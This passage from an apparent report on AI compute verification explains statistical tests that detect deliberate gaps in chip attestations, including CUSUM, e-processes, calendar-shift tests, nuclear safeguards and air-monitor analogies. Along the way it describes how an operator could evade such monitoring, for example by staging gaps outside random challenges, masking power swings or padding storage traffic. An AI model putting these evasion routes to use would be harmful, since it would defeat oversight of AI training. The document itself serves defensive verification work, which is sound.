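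Job placement can also depend on reliability. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that by early 2017, Titan's operators had replaced about 8,500 chips, choosing those they thought most likely to fail. The paper describes a scheduling method that uses chip age to make the largest jobs more reliable. If an operator reserves its newest chips for its largest job, gaps will be more common outside that job, even though the hardware is the cause.

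Watching for longer can separate some of these causes, because jobs end and move while racks and power feeds stay where they are. The equipment is the more likely cause if bursts keep hitting the same racks under successive jobs, and the job is more likely if bursts follow it to new racks. Tiwari and colleagues describe a node that kept reporting an error that normally comes from software, whichever program was running. Diagnostic tests eventually found a hardware fault.

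For this comparison, the verifier needs the operator to tell it which nodes ran each job. An operator that supplied the node lists after the gaps occurred could alter them to fit an innocent explanation. It should therefore send the verifier a hash of each job's node list before the job starts, and reveal the list if a burst of gaps needs explaining. The verifier could then detect changes to a revealed list, and the operator wouldn't have to disclose every job. The verifier would still need another way to check that the listed nodes did the work.

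## Testing whether gaps coincide with workload phases

A workload phase is a period when a cluster does one kind of work, such as loading a model, training it or saving a checkpoint (a copy of the model's state from which training can resume). If the verifier has a job's node list and knows when each phase began and ended, it can test whether those nodes stop sending attestations more often in some phases than in others, much as one might test whether pollution monitors go offline more often on the dirtiest days. An operator might stop attestations while a forbidden run starts up, to boot unapproved firmware, or during the run, to prevent any snapshot from capturing the model's weights. But demanding work can also make hardware fail more often.

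### Counting gaps against time at risk

The simplest test compares the rate of gaps inside the phase with the rate outside it. Suppose the example fleet spends three days of a 30-day month in one phase. The phase has 10% of the time at risk, so if the work makes no difference, it should have about 15 of the month's 150 gaps. If the phase has a share q of the time at risk, the chance that it contains x of N independent gaps is binomial:

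P(x) = [N!/(x!(N − x)!)] × q^x × (1 − q)^(N − x)

The standard deviation is √(Nq(1 − q)), or 3.7 gaps. If the verifier finds 30 gaps in the phase, that is about four standard deviations above the expected number, and the chance of 30 or more is about 1 in 5,600. The test takes the month's total as given, so the verifier doesn't need to know the fleet's normal failure rate.

Time at risk is measured in node-hours. A job that uses 200 of the 1,000 nodes for 15 days runs for half the month but uses only 10% of the node-hours. A verifier that used calendar time would expect 75 gaps from that job and wrongly conclude that 30 was unusually few. Hours when a node was already silent don't count, because no new gap can begin then.

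Poisson regression can take account of several influences at once. The verifier divides the record into cells, for example one per node per hour, and fits

ln(expected gaps) = ln(time at risk) + a + b × phase + c × load + d × weekend + …

Here "phase" is 1 inside the phase and 0 outside, so e^b is the ratio of the gap rate inside the phase to the rate outside when the other factors are equal. With no other factors in the model, the example gives a ratio of 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 3.4.

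A verifier that adjusts for only one measure of load could get the adjustment wrong. When El-Sayed and Schroeder put two measures into one regression, nodes that had run more jobs had more outages, but nodes that were busy more of the time had fewer. The two measures overlap, so neither coefficient gives the effect of working a node harder.

### Shifting the phase calendar

The binomial test and ordinary Poisson regression both assume that gaps occur independently. Suppose 30 of the 150 gaps come from three power cuts that each take down ten nodes. Each power cut that happens to fall inside the phase adds ten gaps to it. The chance of 30 or more gaps in the phase rises from 1 in 5,600 to about 1 in 40, even though the power cuts are unrelated to the workload.

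A calendar-shift test keeps the bursts intact. The verifier leaves the gap record alone and moves the whole phase calendar one hour later, wrapping the end of the month around to the start. It counts the gaps inside the shifted phases, then repeats this for every possible shift. The p-value is the share of calendar positions, including the real one, that have at least as many gaps inside phases as the real calendar. A 30-day month has 720 hourly positions, so the p-value can't be lower than 1 in 720. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) explains that trying every shift doesn't by itself make the test valid. The statistical behaviour of the record must also stay the same under the shifts.

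In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) simulated pairs of unrelated series that tended to stay in one state for several steps at a time. Fisher's exact test, which treats every step as independent, usually found a relationship that didn't exist. Harris then shifted one series by up to 19 steps in each direction and reported a relationship only if the unshifted match was the best of the 39. This test gave a false alarm in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected 869 of 1,000 related ones. Harris proved that the test's false-alarm rate can't exceed 5% if at least one series is stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

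Gap records and training calendars may not be stationary. Failure rates drifted widely at Meta and were higher on weekdays at Los Alamos. If phases usually start on weekdays, shifting the calendar by a few days will move them into quieter periods and make the real calendar look suspicious. Shifting by whole weeks avoids this, but a year of data then gives only 52 positions, so the p-value can't go below about 2%.

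Long phases cause a different problem. If the phase is a single three-day block and a burst of 20 gaps falls inside it, about 72 of the 720 positions still cover the burst. The p-value could then be anything up to about 10%, which is reasonable, since the burst had a 10% chance of landing there. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns of the same problem in matching brain recordings to speech and other sounds, where small shifts barely change a slowly varying signal, so a short recording offers too few independent shifts. A verifier would learn more from 36 two-hour phases scattered over the month than from one 72-hour block.

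Astronomers use time shifts to check whether two gravitational-wave detectors responded to the same event. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (Liang, Dyson and colleagues, 2025) examines how reliable such tests are when each record depends on its own past. For a single moment in the middle of two unrelated stationary records, the false-alarm rate is at most about four times the nominal rate, however strong that dependence is. For the latest moment, there is no such limit unless the dependence fades with time. A verifier that notices a suspicious burst today should therefore repeat the test once it has later data.

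### How much work affects failure

If heavy load doubles the natural failure rate during the phase, 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%, of the month's gaps should fall in it. That is 27 gaps, so 30 would be ordinary. The table evaluates the same count under different assumptions about load.

| Natural failure rate in the phase, relative to the rest of the month | Expected gaps in the phase | Chance of 30 or more |
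|---|---|---|
| The same | 15 | 1 in 5,600 |
| 1.5 times | 21 | 3% |
| 2 times | 27 | 31% |
| 2.5 times | 33 | 73% |

A doubling is plausible, since failures at Los Alamos were twice as common at the busiest time of day as at the quietest, and also varied between users. The figures for AI training are harder to interpret. In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) classified 428 failure reports from a large commercial AI platform, where jobs used 941 chips on average. Of these failures, 74.1% happened during iterative training, the long stage in which the model learns from one batch of data after another, and 21.3% happened while the job was launching.

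Jiang and colleagues don't say what share of running time training took, so their failure shares don't show that training is the risky phase. Estimates of that share from other clusters differ widely. Lablup measured an average loading time of 33 minutes, and its 24 recorded training runs lasted 1,294 hours in total. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 95–97% effective training time. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance job on 4,864 chips that started up 26 times in 21 hours. Large jobs at ByteDance typically took six or seven minutes to start. The table applies each estimate to the failure shares in L4.

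| Basis for the estimate | Share of time spent launching | Implied failure rate per hour of launching, relative to training |
|---|---|---|
| Lablup: 33 minutes per run | 1% | 28 times |
| *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*: 95% effective, if the rest was launching | 5% | 5.5 times |
| Li and colleagues: 26 startups in 21 hours | 13% | 1.9 times |

By all three estimates, an hour of launching is riskier than an hour of training. Training would be the riskier phase only if launching took more than 22% of running time. These ratios are very rough because they combine data from different platforms. Many launch failures come from wrong settings or incompatible software, which can stop a job without stopping the node's attestations.

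Restarts can create clusters of failures too. Li and colleagues describe a job that failed during startup because 252 nodes tried to download the same software package and overloaded the service that supplied it. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that a restart can also assign a job to machines that are already degraded, which then cause new faults.

Such a pattern can be fragile, as Lablup's data show. Of the ten failures Lablup could trace to a node and time, three happened within two hours of a session's start. Those hours made up at most about 4% of the training time, so the binomial test gives a p-value of 0.5%. But two of the three failures were on the same node on the same day. Counting them as one raises the p-value to 4%, and an analyst might choose the two-hour limit only after seeing the data.

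There are good physical reasons to expect hardware failures to depend on load. In *PACER*, Jain, Morris and colleagues (2026) measured the power draw of AMD chips rated at 750 watts. Running language models frequently pushed the chips over that limit, usually by less than 20% but occasionally by 70%, because the work changed faster than the chips' power controls could react. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) attributes sudden jumps in power and heat to checkpoints and moments when chips synchronize. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) explain that some manufacturing defects cause errors only at certain temperatures, voltages or workloads, so heavy training can expose defects that factory tests missed.

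None of these studies measured how much the failure rate rises in a particular phase. The evidence on heat suggests that extreme temperatures affect failures more than average temperatures do. El-Sayed and Schroeder found no link between a node's average temperature and its hardware failures, but they found that a node was about 40 times as likely as usual to have a hardware failure on the day after a fan broke.

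### Separating load from intent

The verifier can compare the suspect phase with declared, permitted jobs that put the same load on the chips. Suppose the suspect phase had 30 gaps, and permitted jobs with the same power draw ran for the same number of node-hours. If those jobs had 26 gaps, load would explain the result well. If each of the 56 gaps were equally likely to fall in either group, 30 or more would fall in the suspect phase 34% of the time. If the permitted jobs had only 12 gaps, the chance of 30 or more of the 42 falling in the suspect phase would be 0.4%, and the verifier would need another explanation. This comparison is impossible if the largest training run loads the chips more heavily than any of the operator's other jobs.

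Matching jobs on average power may not be enough. Jain and colleagues show a chip whose power looked steady when averaged over 50 milliseconds but repeatedly jumped above its limit in one-millisecond readings. Lablup's monitoring system took readings every 30 seconds, so two jobs could have the same recorded power but put quite different stress on the hardware. The verifier should therefore match the type of work as well. It should also use readings from before each gap, because a node that the operator has switched off draws no power.

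Error codes provide a check that depends less on measuring load. If heavy work causes more chip faults, it should also produce more of the error codes that accompany them, whereas a deliberate shutdown can happen without a fault. Suppose 57 of the 120 gaps outside the phase came with an error code, but only 8 of the 30 inside it did. If codes were equally common in both groups, a share this low inside the phase would occur about 3% of the time. Load could still be responsible if it mainly caused faults that leave no code, such as network problems.

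We can infer much less about an individual gap from a missing code. Of the 13 failures that Lablup attributed to chip hardware, 3 had no code at all. One chip never produced a code, even though it replaced 254 faulty rows of memory with spares over 55 days, until its server could no longer detect it. Codes can also appear without a failure, as with the mostly benign NVLink errors that Cui and colleagues studied on Delta.

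Some faults have warning signs. Sun and colleagues found that overheating faults tended to follow sustained high temperatures and automatic slowdowns, while memory faults tended to follow error counts and changes in spare-row use. If one chip runs hot while others doing the same task in the same server stay cool, the workload probably isn't the only cause. If the verifier collects these readings continuously, an operator that wants to fake a warning sign has to do so before the gap.

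Shavit and Baker et al. proposed randomly timed challenges so that operators couldn't prepare for a check. The random timing also lets the verifier compare the failure rate just after challenges with the rate at other times. Heavy work may cause a node to fail, but it can't make failures more common after challenges whose times the verifier drew at random.

Suppose the verifier challenges each chip 0.1 times a day, the rate in Shavit's example, and every node signals once a minute that it is still running. The example fleet would receive 24,000 challenges a month. The minutes immediately after a challenge make up about 0.06% of all node-minutes. If gaps were unrelated to challenges, those minutes would contain an average of about 0.08 of the 150 gaps, and the chance of their containing three or more would be about 1 in 11,000.

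To allow for bursts, the verifier can redraw the challenge schedule thousands of times by the same random procedure and count how many gaps coincide with challenges each time. Unlike a calendar shift, this doesn't require a steady failure rate, because the verifier knows how it chose the times. Coincidences could still have an innocent cause, since a challenge that pauses a chip and copies its memory might itself trigger a crash. Trying the challenges on trusted fleets would show how often that happens. The test won't catch an operator that answers every challenge and stages its gaps at other times.

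### Where the phase calendar comes from

Tests that compare workload phases need a calendar of when each phase ran, and the operator may be the only party that has one. An operator running a forbidden job won't list it. As with node lists, if the operator sends the verifier a hash of the calendar in advance, the verifier can detect later changes but not false entries.

Electricity use could provide an independent record of workload phases. In a large training run, thousands of chips raise and lower their power use together as they compute, exchange results and wait for checkpoints, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026). These swings are large enough to appear in a data centre's total demand. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) reports swings of up to hundreds of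 megawatts within seconds.

Operators have a legitimate reason to hide these power swings, which can damage equipment and destabilize the grid. *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for server racks that makes the swings look gradual from outside, though a meter between that supply and the chips could still record them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that runs on the chips and draws extra power to fill the dips. It completely removed the training pulses, and a meter closer to the chips wouldn't recover them.

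Storage traffic may also reveal workload phases. Lablup divided its cluster's record into phases without using the training software's own log. It labelled a period as saving if the cluster wrote more than 20 gigabytes a second to storage, as loading if the chips were less than half busy and the cluster read more than 2 gigabytes a second, and as training otherwise. This method found 523 checkpoints in 55 days. The rule for saving depends only on traffic volume, so a verifier with a tap on the storage network could apply it even if the data were encrypted. The operator could try to defeat this rule by sending meaningless data. Neither power nor traffic volume would show whether a training run was permitted.

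The verifier also needs to time the start of each gap precisely enough for the phase it is testing. Lablup's checkpoints took about 18 to 32 seconds to save and, during most of the record, were about 134 minutes apart. If chips report hourly, a gap could have started at any point within an hour, and about 45% of such hours would include a checkpoint by chance. Hourly reports might be enough to test whether gaps coincide with a training run that lasts days, but testing whether they coincide with checkpoints would require reports every few seconds.

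## Detecting a sudden change in the rate of gaps

An operator may be honest for months before it starts tampering. If it then keeps adding deliberate gaps, the rate rises on a date the verifier doesn't know, called the change point. Monthly totals can miss such a rise. If the example fleet's rate goes from five to seven gaps a day after day 20 of a 30-day month, the expected total is 170, and the threshold of 171 would catch the change slightly less than half the time.

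A verifier reviewing a finished record has data from before and after any change, so it can run a single test of whether and when the rate of gaps changed. If it monitors a live record instead, it must decide every day whether to raise an alarm, and a false alarm is almost certain eventually. Engineers therefore judge live tests by the average time until a false alarm, called the average run length, and by the detection delay, the average time between a real change and the alarm.

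### The CUSUM test

The best-known live test is the CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which Ewan Page introduced in the 1950s. Suppose the verifier wants to detect a rise from five gaps a day to seven. For a day with x gaps, the likelihood ratio between the new rate and the old one is

(e⁻⁷7ˣ/x!) / (e⁻⁵5ˣ/x!) = (7/5)ˣe⁻²

Its logarithm is x ln(7/5) − 2, or 0.336x − 2. Adding up these daily values from a supposed change date gives the evidence for a change on that date. The verifier doesn't know the date, so it wants the one with the highest total. It can find this without going back over the record. Whenever the running total falls below zero, the days so far count against a change, and the verifier does better to start again from zero the next day:

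Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.336xₜ − 2)

*Poisson-FOCuS* (Ward, Dilillo and colleagues, 2022) gives the general formula for the daily value, which is x ln μ − λ(μ − 1) for detecting a rise in the rate from λ to μλ.

Here is the calculation for five days of invented counts.

| Day | Gaps | Value for the day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
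| 4 | 3 | −0.99 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

At the old rate, the daily value averages −0.32, so the total keeps returning to zero. At seven gaps a day, the daily value averages 0.36, so the total tends to rise. If the alarm threshold is 5.9, detection takes about 17 days, and by then the operator has added about 34 deliberate gaps.

The threshold of 5.9 is the natural logarithm of 365. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) proves that this threshold gives an average of at least 365 days until a false alarm. This guarantee is very conservative. For Poisson counts averaging five a day, the true average is about eight years, according to a standard approximation. A verifier willing to accept one false alarm a year could lower the threshold to about 3.85, which would cut the detection delay to about 11 days.

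If the verifier knows the rates before and after the change, no test with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay than the CUSUM. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) credits the proofs to several later researchers. But the operator chooses the new rate. A CUSUM designed for a rise to seven would take about five days to detect a rise to ten, and about two months to detect a rise to six.

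### When the new rate is unknown

The generalized likelihood ratio test covers every possible new rate. For each possible change date, it uses the rate that best fits the days since then. If those days had a gaps and the verifier expected b, with a greater than b, the score is

a ln(a/b) − (a − b)

The test takes the highest score over all dates. In the example fleet, 75 gaps in the last ten days, when 50 were expected, would score 5.4. Thirty gaps in the last three days, when 15 were expected, would score 5.8, so the shorter burst is slightly stronger evidence. The alarm threshold has to be higher than that of a CUSUM with the same average run length, because the test searches over rates as well as dates.

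Ward and colleagues developed a fast version of this test for small satellites that watch for gamma-ray bursts, flashes from distant exploding stars. In eight days of data from the Fermi space telescope, it found all six bursts that the telescope's own software had detected, and another event that matched an entry in a catalogue of possible missed bursts.

The method needs a good estimate of the normal rate, which is easier to get in orbit because the background changes over minutes to days and most bursts last seconds. Ward and colleagues could estimate the background from recent data, leaving out the last four seconds. A verifier can't separate drift from tampering this way, since either could raise the gap rate for weeks.

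Bayesian online detection instead calculates a probability for each possible date of the last change, and updates these probabilities every day. The verifier must set the chance of a change in advance. Suppose it is sure that the rate is five gaps a day today, gives each later day a 1 in 365 chance of a change, and assumes that the rate can only change to seven. After ten days with seven gaps each, the probability that the rate has changed would be 24%. After 15 days it would be 66%. The full method averages over many possible rates. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) describes a version with guarantees on delay and false alarms even when both the old and the new distribution are unknown.

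For a finished record that may contain several changes, penalized segmentation is more convenient. It divides the record into stretches, each with its own constant rate. Every extra division improves the fit, so the method keeps a division only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than the penalty for adding it.

Suppose a 60-day record has 200 gaps in the first 40 days and 140 in the last 20. A single rate for the whole record would be 5.67 a day. Using five and then seven instead improves the log-likelihood by

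200 ln(5/5.67) + 140 ln(7/5.67) ≈ 4.55

A common penalty, the Bayesian information criterion, is half the natural logarithm of the record's length for each extra quantity estimated. Dividing the record adds two quantities, the date of the change and the second rate, so the penalty is ln 60, or 4.1, and the method keeps the division by a narrow margin.

### Checking every day

An ordinary p-value is valid for one planned look at the data. If the verifier recalculates the p-value every day and raises an alarm the first time it falls below 5%, the verifier will eventually accuse any honest operator. E-processes avoid this problem because they remain valid however often the verifier checks them.

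An e-process works like a bet against the natural-failure model. The verifier starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it each day by the likelihood ratio for that day's x gaps, (7/5)ˣe⁻². If the gaps are Poisson with a mean of five, this multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair. The verifier's expected capital then never exceeds the starting unit, whatever rule it uses to decide when to stop. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 units is therefore at most 1 in 20, even with daily checks for years. This bound also holds if the honest rate is below five, because the multiplier then averages less than 1, but it fails if the rate is above five.

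Shin and colleagues turn these bets into a test for change. The verifier starts a new one-unit bet every day and adds up the capital from all of them. Since each bet is fair at best, the expected total when the verifier stops can't exceed the expected number of days. If the verifier stops only when the total reaches 365, a false alarm takes at least 365 days on average. The same guarantee covers the CUSUM, which follows only the most successful bet, because that bet's capital can't exceed the total.

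The verifier can also divide each day's stake among several possible new rates. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains that this keeps the guarantee. Dividing the stake equally among rates of six, seven and ten would delay detection of a rise to seven by at most about three days.

An average of a year before a false alarm still allows one in the first month. According to Saha and Ramdas, if the total has to reach A, the chance of a false alarm within m days is at most m/A. For A = 365, that is at most about 8% in the first 30 days. To limit the chance to at most 5% over a whole year, the verifier could set A to 7,300. The CUSUM threshold would then be 8.9, and detecting a rise to seven would take about 25 days. The verifier can also limit the chance of ever having a false alarm, but then the delay grows the longer the operator waits before tampering.

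Saha and Ramdas's main contribution is a test for a verifier that doesn't know the old distribution either. The test checks whether any single, unchanging distribution could explain the whole record, so the verifier doesn't need a trusted baseline. However, if an operator tampered at a steady rate from the first day, there would be no change to detect.

These guarantees are hard to confirm with real logs. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can estimate an average run length longer than the available records without further assumptions. Lablup's 55 days of data, for example, couldn't show whether a test gives one false alarm a year or one a decade.

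### Counts that vary too much

Most research on monitoring Poisson counts assumes that they stay Poisson even after a change, according to *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023), and it is unclear how well the tests work otherwise. Overdispersion clearly harms the CUSUM. If the example fleet's daily counts have a mean of five and a variance of 12, a threshold of 5.9 gives a false alarm about every four months instead of every eight years. A day with 15 gaps, which such a fleet has about once in 60 days, adds 3.05 to the total, so two in a row would set off the alarm.

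The remedy is to calculate the daily value from the negative binomial distribution. For a rise from μ₀ to μ₁ with the same k, it is

x ln[μ₁(k + μ₀)/(μ₀(k + μ₁))] − k ln[(k + μ₁)/(k + μ₀)]

With k = 3.6, this is 0.127x − 0.75. A day with 15 gaps now adds only about 1.2. If the model is right, the threshold of 5.9 again guarantees an average of at least a year before a false alarm. But detecting a rise to seven gaps a day now takes about six weeks, enough time for the operator to add more than 80 deliberate gaps. Dividing the Poisson values by the index of dispersion, 2.4, gives a similar delay but no formal guarantee. In the segmentation example, the same division would reduce the improvement from 4.55 to 1.9, so the method would no longer find a change.

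Regular cycles need a different adjustment. If gaps are twice as common on weekdays as at weekends, the example fleet should average 5.83 gaps on a weekday and 2.92 on a Saturday or Sunday. To detect a 40% rise with the Poisson version, the verifier would subtract 2.33 on weekdays and 1.17 at weekends, instead of 2 every day. *Quickest detection in practice in presence of seasonality* (2020) adapts the CUSUM to seasonal patterns in call-centre data.

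The negative binomial version also assumes that the number of gaps on one day is independent of the number on the next. If a driver bug raises the rate for weeks, the CUSUM will correctly detect the change and raise an alarm.

### Finding the cause of a change

The next step is to compare the date of the change with the operator's log of driver, firmware and health-check updates, as Kokolis and colleagues did for Meta's clusters. Plotting each type of failure separately helped them do this.

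A matching date can be weak evidence because the date of the change is only an estimate. In a finished record, the estimated date of a rise from five to seven gaps a day has a standard error of about a week, even if the counts are Poisson and the verifier knows both rates. If the operator installs an update every two weeks, some update will always fall within a week of the estimate. The date is more useful when the change is large, because the error for a rise from five to ten gaps a day is only one or two days.

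The order of events can also mislead. Kokolis and colleagues explain that Meta usually added a health check after someone reported a problem that the existing checks had missed, so some updates are a response to failures that had already begun.

The verifier could ask the operator to install an update on half the racks first and on the rest a month later. If the update causes gaps, the rate should rise in each half when that half receives it. But an operator that knows the schedule can time its deliberate gaps to match the schedule.

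A verifier is harder to fool if it uses a comparison fleet, which received the same update but whose operator has no reason to tamper, such as a university cluster or a fleet the verifier runs itself. Suppose the example fleet and a comparison fleet of the same size both averaged five gaps a day before an update, and the example fleet has 210 gaps in the 30 days after it. If the comparison fleet has 205, the update probably explains the rise. If it has only 150, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 1,000 if gaps are independent, or about 2% of the time if both fleets have an index of dispersion of 2.4.

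The verifier can turn this comparison into a daily test. Shin and colleagues describe a general test for two streams of data that should have the same distribution, and it has a simple version for Poisson gaps in two equal fleets. If the fleets' rates are equal, each new gap is equally likely to come from either fleet. If the suspect fleet's rate has risen to seven while the other stays at five, a gap has a 7/12 chance of coming from the suspect fleet. The verifier therefore multiplies its capital by 7/6 for every gap in the suspect fleet and by 5/6 for every gap in the comparison fleet.

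This bet is fair whatever the common rate is, even if it changes every day, so a bug that affects both fleets equally won't raise the false-alarm rate. Detection takes longer, about a month instead of 17 days, because the comparison fleet's gaps are random too. Pooling several comparison fleets would bring the delay closer to 17 days.

The fleets also have to be alike in relevant ways, and Meta's two clusters show that a shared design isn't enough. The verifier can adjust for a stable difference by using the ratio of the two rates before the update, but this doesn't help if the update causes crashes only in large training runs and the comparison fleet has no such runs.

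### Sequential tests in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have studied this kind of problem for decades. A plant that processes plutonium measures what enters, what leaves and what remains. For each period, it calculates a material balance:

starting inventory + material in − material out − final inventory

If nothing is missing, the true balance is zero, but the calculated balance rarely is, because of measurement errors. The inspectors need to tell whether a run of positive balances comes from those errors or from diversion, the deliberate removal of material. They have one great advantage over a verifier of attestations, because they know from conservation of mass that the honest balance is zero, whereas the verifier has to estimate the honest rate of gaps.

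Researchers were applying sequential tests to these balances by the early 1980s. Markin and Shipley (1982), in *Timely Detection of Materials Loss*, compared several, including Page's. For a balance x with standard deviation σ, Page's test is

Pⱼ = max(0, Pⱼ₋₁ + xⱼ/σⱼ − k)

This is a CUSUM for normally distributed data, with k set to half the loss per period that inspectors want to detect. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain that analysts usually choose the alarm threshold by simulation, often so that an honest plant has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year. They recommend running two versions together, one with a large k and a low threshold to catch sudden losses, and one with a small k and a high threshold to catch slow losses.

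Errors in successive balances are correlated. If the plant overestimates its inventory at the end of a month, that month's balance will be too low and the next month's too high. Analysts can correct for this by predicting each balance from the earlier ones and testing only the difference between the actual balance and the prediction. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, simulated a year of monthly balances at a plant. The table shows how often four tests detected a steady loss of 0.3 standard deviations a month, or a single loss of three standard deviations in the sixth month. The last row is a theoretical limit, because reaching it requires knowing the pattern of losses in advance.

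| Test | Large inventory, steady loss | Large inventory, sudden loss | Small inventory, steady loss | Small inventory, sudden loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each balance separately | 7% | 58% | 7% | 60% |
| Page's test, corrected balances | 71% | 99% | 9% | 63% |
| Two Page's tests, corrected balances | 74% | 98% | 10% | 76% |
| Best possible test | 82% | 100% | 15% | 98% |

With a large inventory, most of the error comes from measuring that inventory and cancels out from one month to the next. Page's test then detects a steady loss ten times as often as checking each balance separately. With a small inventory, persistent errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, matter more. They push every balance in the same direction, so even the best possible test can barely distinguish them from a steady loss. A CUSUM on attestation gaps has the same difficulty when the honest gap rate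 drifts.

A further problem at large plants is that errors grow with the amount processed. Inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which requires a standard deviation of no more than about 2.4 kilograms. In an example from Bonner and colleagues, a plant processes 800 kilograms a year with an error of 0.5%, which gives a standard deviation of 4 kilograms. A yearly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would then detect an 8-kilogram loss only about 64% of the time. Marvin Miller of MIT concluded in 1990 that the International Atomic Energy Agency couldn't meet its detection goals at large plutonium plants, according to *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*.

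More frequent testing doesn't solve this. Research has shown that a single yearly test is more likely than monthly tests to catch an operator that spreads its diversion over the year in the way that best avoids detection. Some specialists in the 1980s had expected monthly balances to detect more. Monthly tests are better at detecting a sudden loss, and they find it sooner. An operator can also take half the material late in one year and half early in the next, so that neither yearly test covers the full amount.

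Sequential tests also depend on unfalsified data. Nuclear plants collect frequent readings of volume, density and temperature, which could reveal a sudden diversion within days. But Burr, Hamada and colleagues (2015) warn in *Hybrid Statistical Testing for Nuclear Material Accounting Data and/or Process Monitoring Data* that international inspectors had no agreed way to authenticate the operator's readings. An operator could also replace plutonium solution in a tank with another liquid of the same density, leaving those readings unchanged. For the main accounts, inspectors measure a random sample of items themselves and compare the results with the operator's figures. A discrepancy may come from falsification or from a fault in either side's instruments, so it too needs investigation.

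Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failures in the strongest nuclear verification systems, which combine accounting with on-site inspections, surveillance and intelligence from governments. An earlier system that concentrated on declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. A change-point test on attestations would likewise miss chips that the operator never declared, because those chips have no record of gaps to test.

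## Deliberate gaps found in other monitoring records

Researchers who study air pollution and fishing have worked on missing reports, a problem closer to missing attestations than the search for missing material in nuclear accounting. Some of the monitors they study break down, and people switch others off.

### Air monitors that stop before bad air arrives

In the United States, state and local agencies measure their own air quality, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses the readings to decide which areas meet national standards. Areas that fail face costly restrictions on industry. A monitor can usually miss up to 25% of its required readings, and the EPA ignores the missing days, so an agency could improve its average by skipping the dirtiest days.

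In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed two lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap since it was installed about ten years earlier. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether the monitor tended to stop recording when the authorities expected bad air. It didn't try to explain the 2013 gap.

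Mu and colleagues took their evidence of motive from pollution alerts. Local agencies warn the public, often a day ahead, when they forecast air dirty enough to break the federal standards, so an alert shows when the authorities expected a damaging reading. Alerts and breakdowns are unlikely to coincide for innocent reasons, because the monitors can measure far dirtier air than they normally encounter. Weather could in principle cause both, but when the researchers trained several models to predict missing days from the weather, none did better than always predicting that the monitor would work.

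Jersey City had 21 separate alert episodes between 2007 and 2014. The researchers compared how often the monitor had data within three days of an alert and 11 to 30 days away. It had data on 88% of the more distant days, and the share was about 10 percentage points lower near alerts. The drop was largest on the day of the alert and the day before, at 28.6 points, or 33% of the usual rate. With only 21 alerts, this means the monitor missed eight or nine of 21 days when it would normally have missed two or three.

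Mu and colleagues drew 21 false alert dates at random, each at least a month from any real alert, and repeated this 5,000 times to see how often chance would produce such a result. Only 1.4% of the draws gave a change as large, in either direction.

They then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and guarded against chance findings in three ways:

- They plotted all the p-values. If no agency were skipping alerts, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but there were too many below 0.05.
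- They checked the direction of the effect. Chance should produce about as many monitors that worked unusually well around alerts as monitors that worked unusually badly. The excess of small p-values came from monitors that worked badly.
- They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged monitors. It sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank/N, and flags that monitor and all those before it.

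A verifier could use the same procedure on the example fleet's 100 racks. A single suspicious rack would need a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but if ten racks looked suspicious, 0.005 would be low enough for all of them.

About 159 monitors, or 11.7%, had a p-value of 0.05 or less. Chance alone would produce about 68, so it may explain as many as four in ten of these results. Such a list can help investigators decide where to look, but it proves little about any one monitor.

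Two other patterns make deliberate shutdowns more plausible. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the suspicious monitors, including 23 of the 86 tested around Phoenix, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but few suspicious ones. This clustering is weaker evidence than it looks, because monitors in one city share alert dates and may share technicians, so one staff shortage during an alert could affect several at once. Within a given state, a monitor was also 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county was violating the federal standards, and this link is harder to attribute to innocent causes.

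EPA staff who saw Mu and colleagues' results suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The researchers replied that such maintenance would have made the monitors miss the peaks they were supposed to record. That is a good reason to distrust the averages, but it doesn't rule out badly timed maintenance.

### Measuring the air while monitors are off

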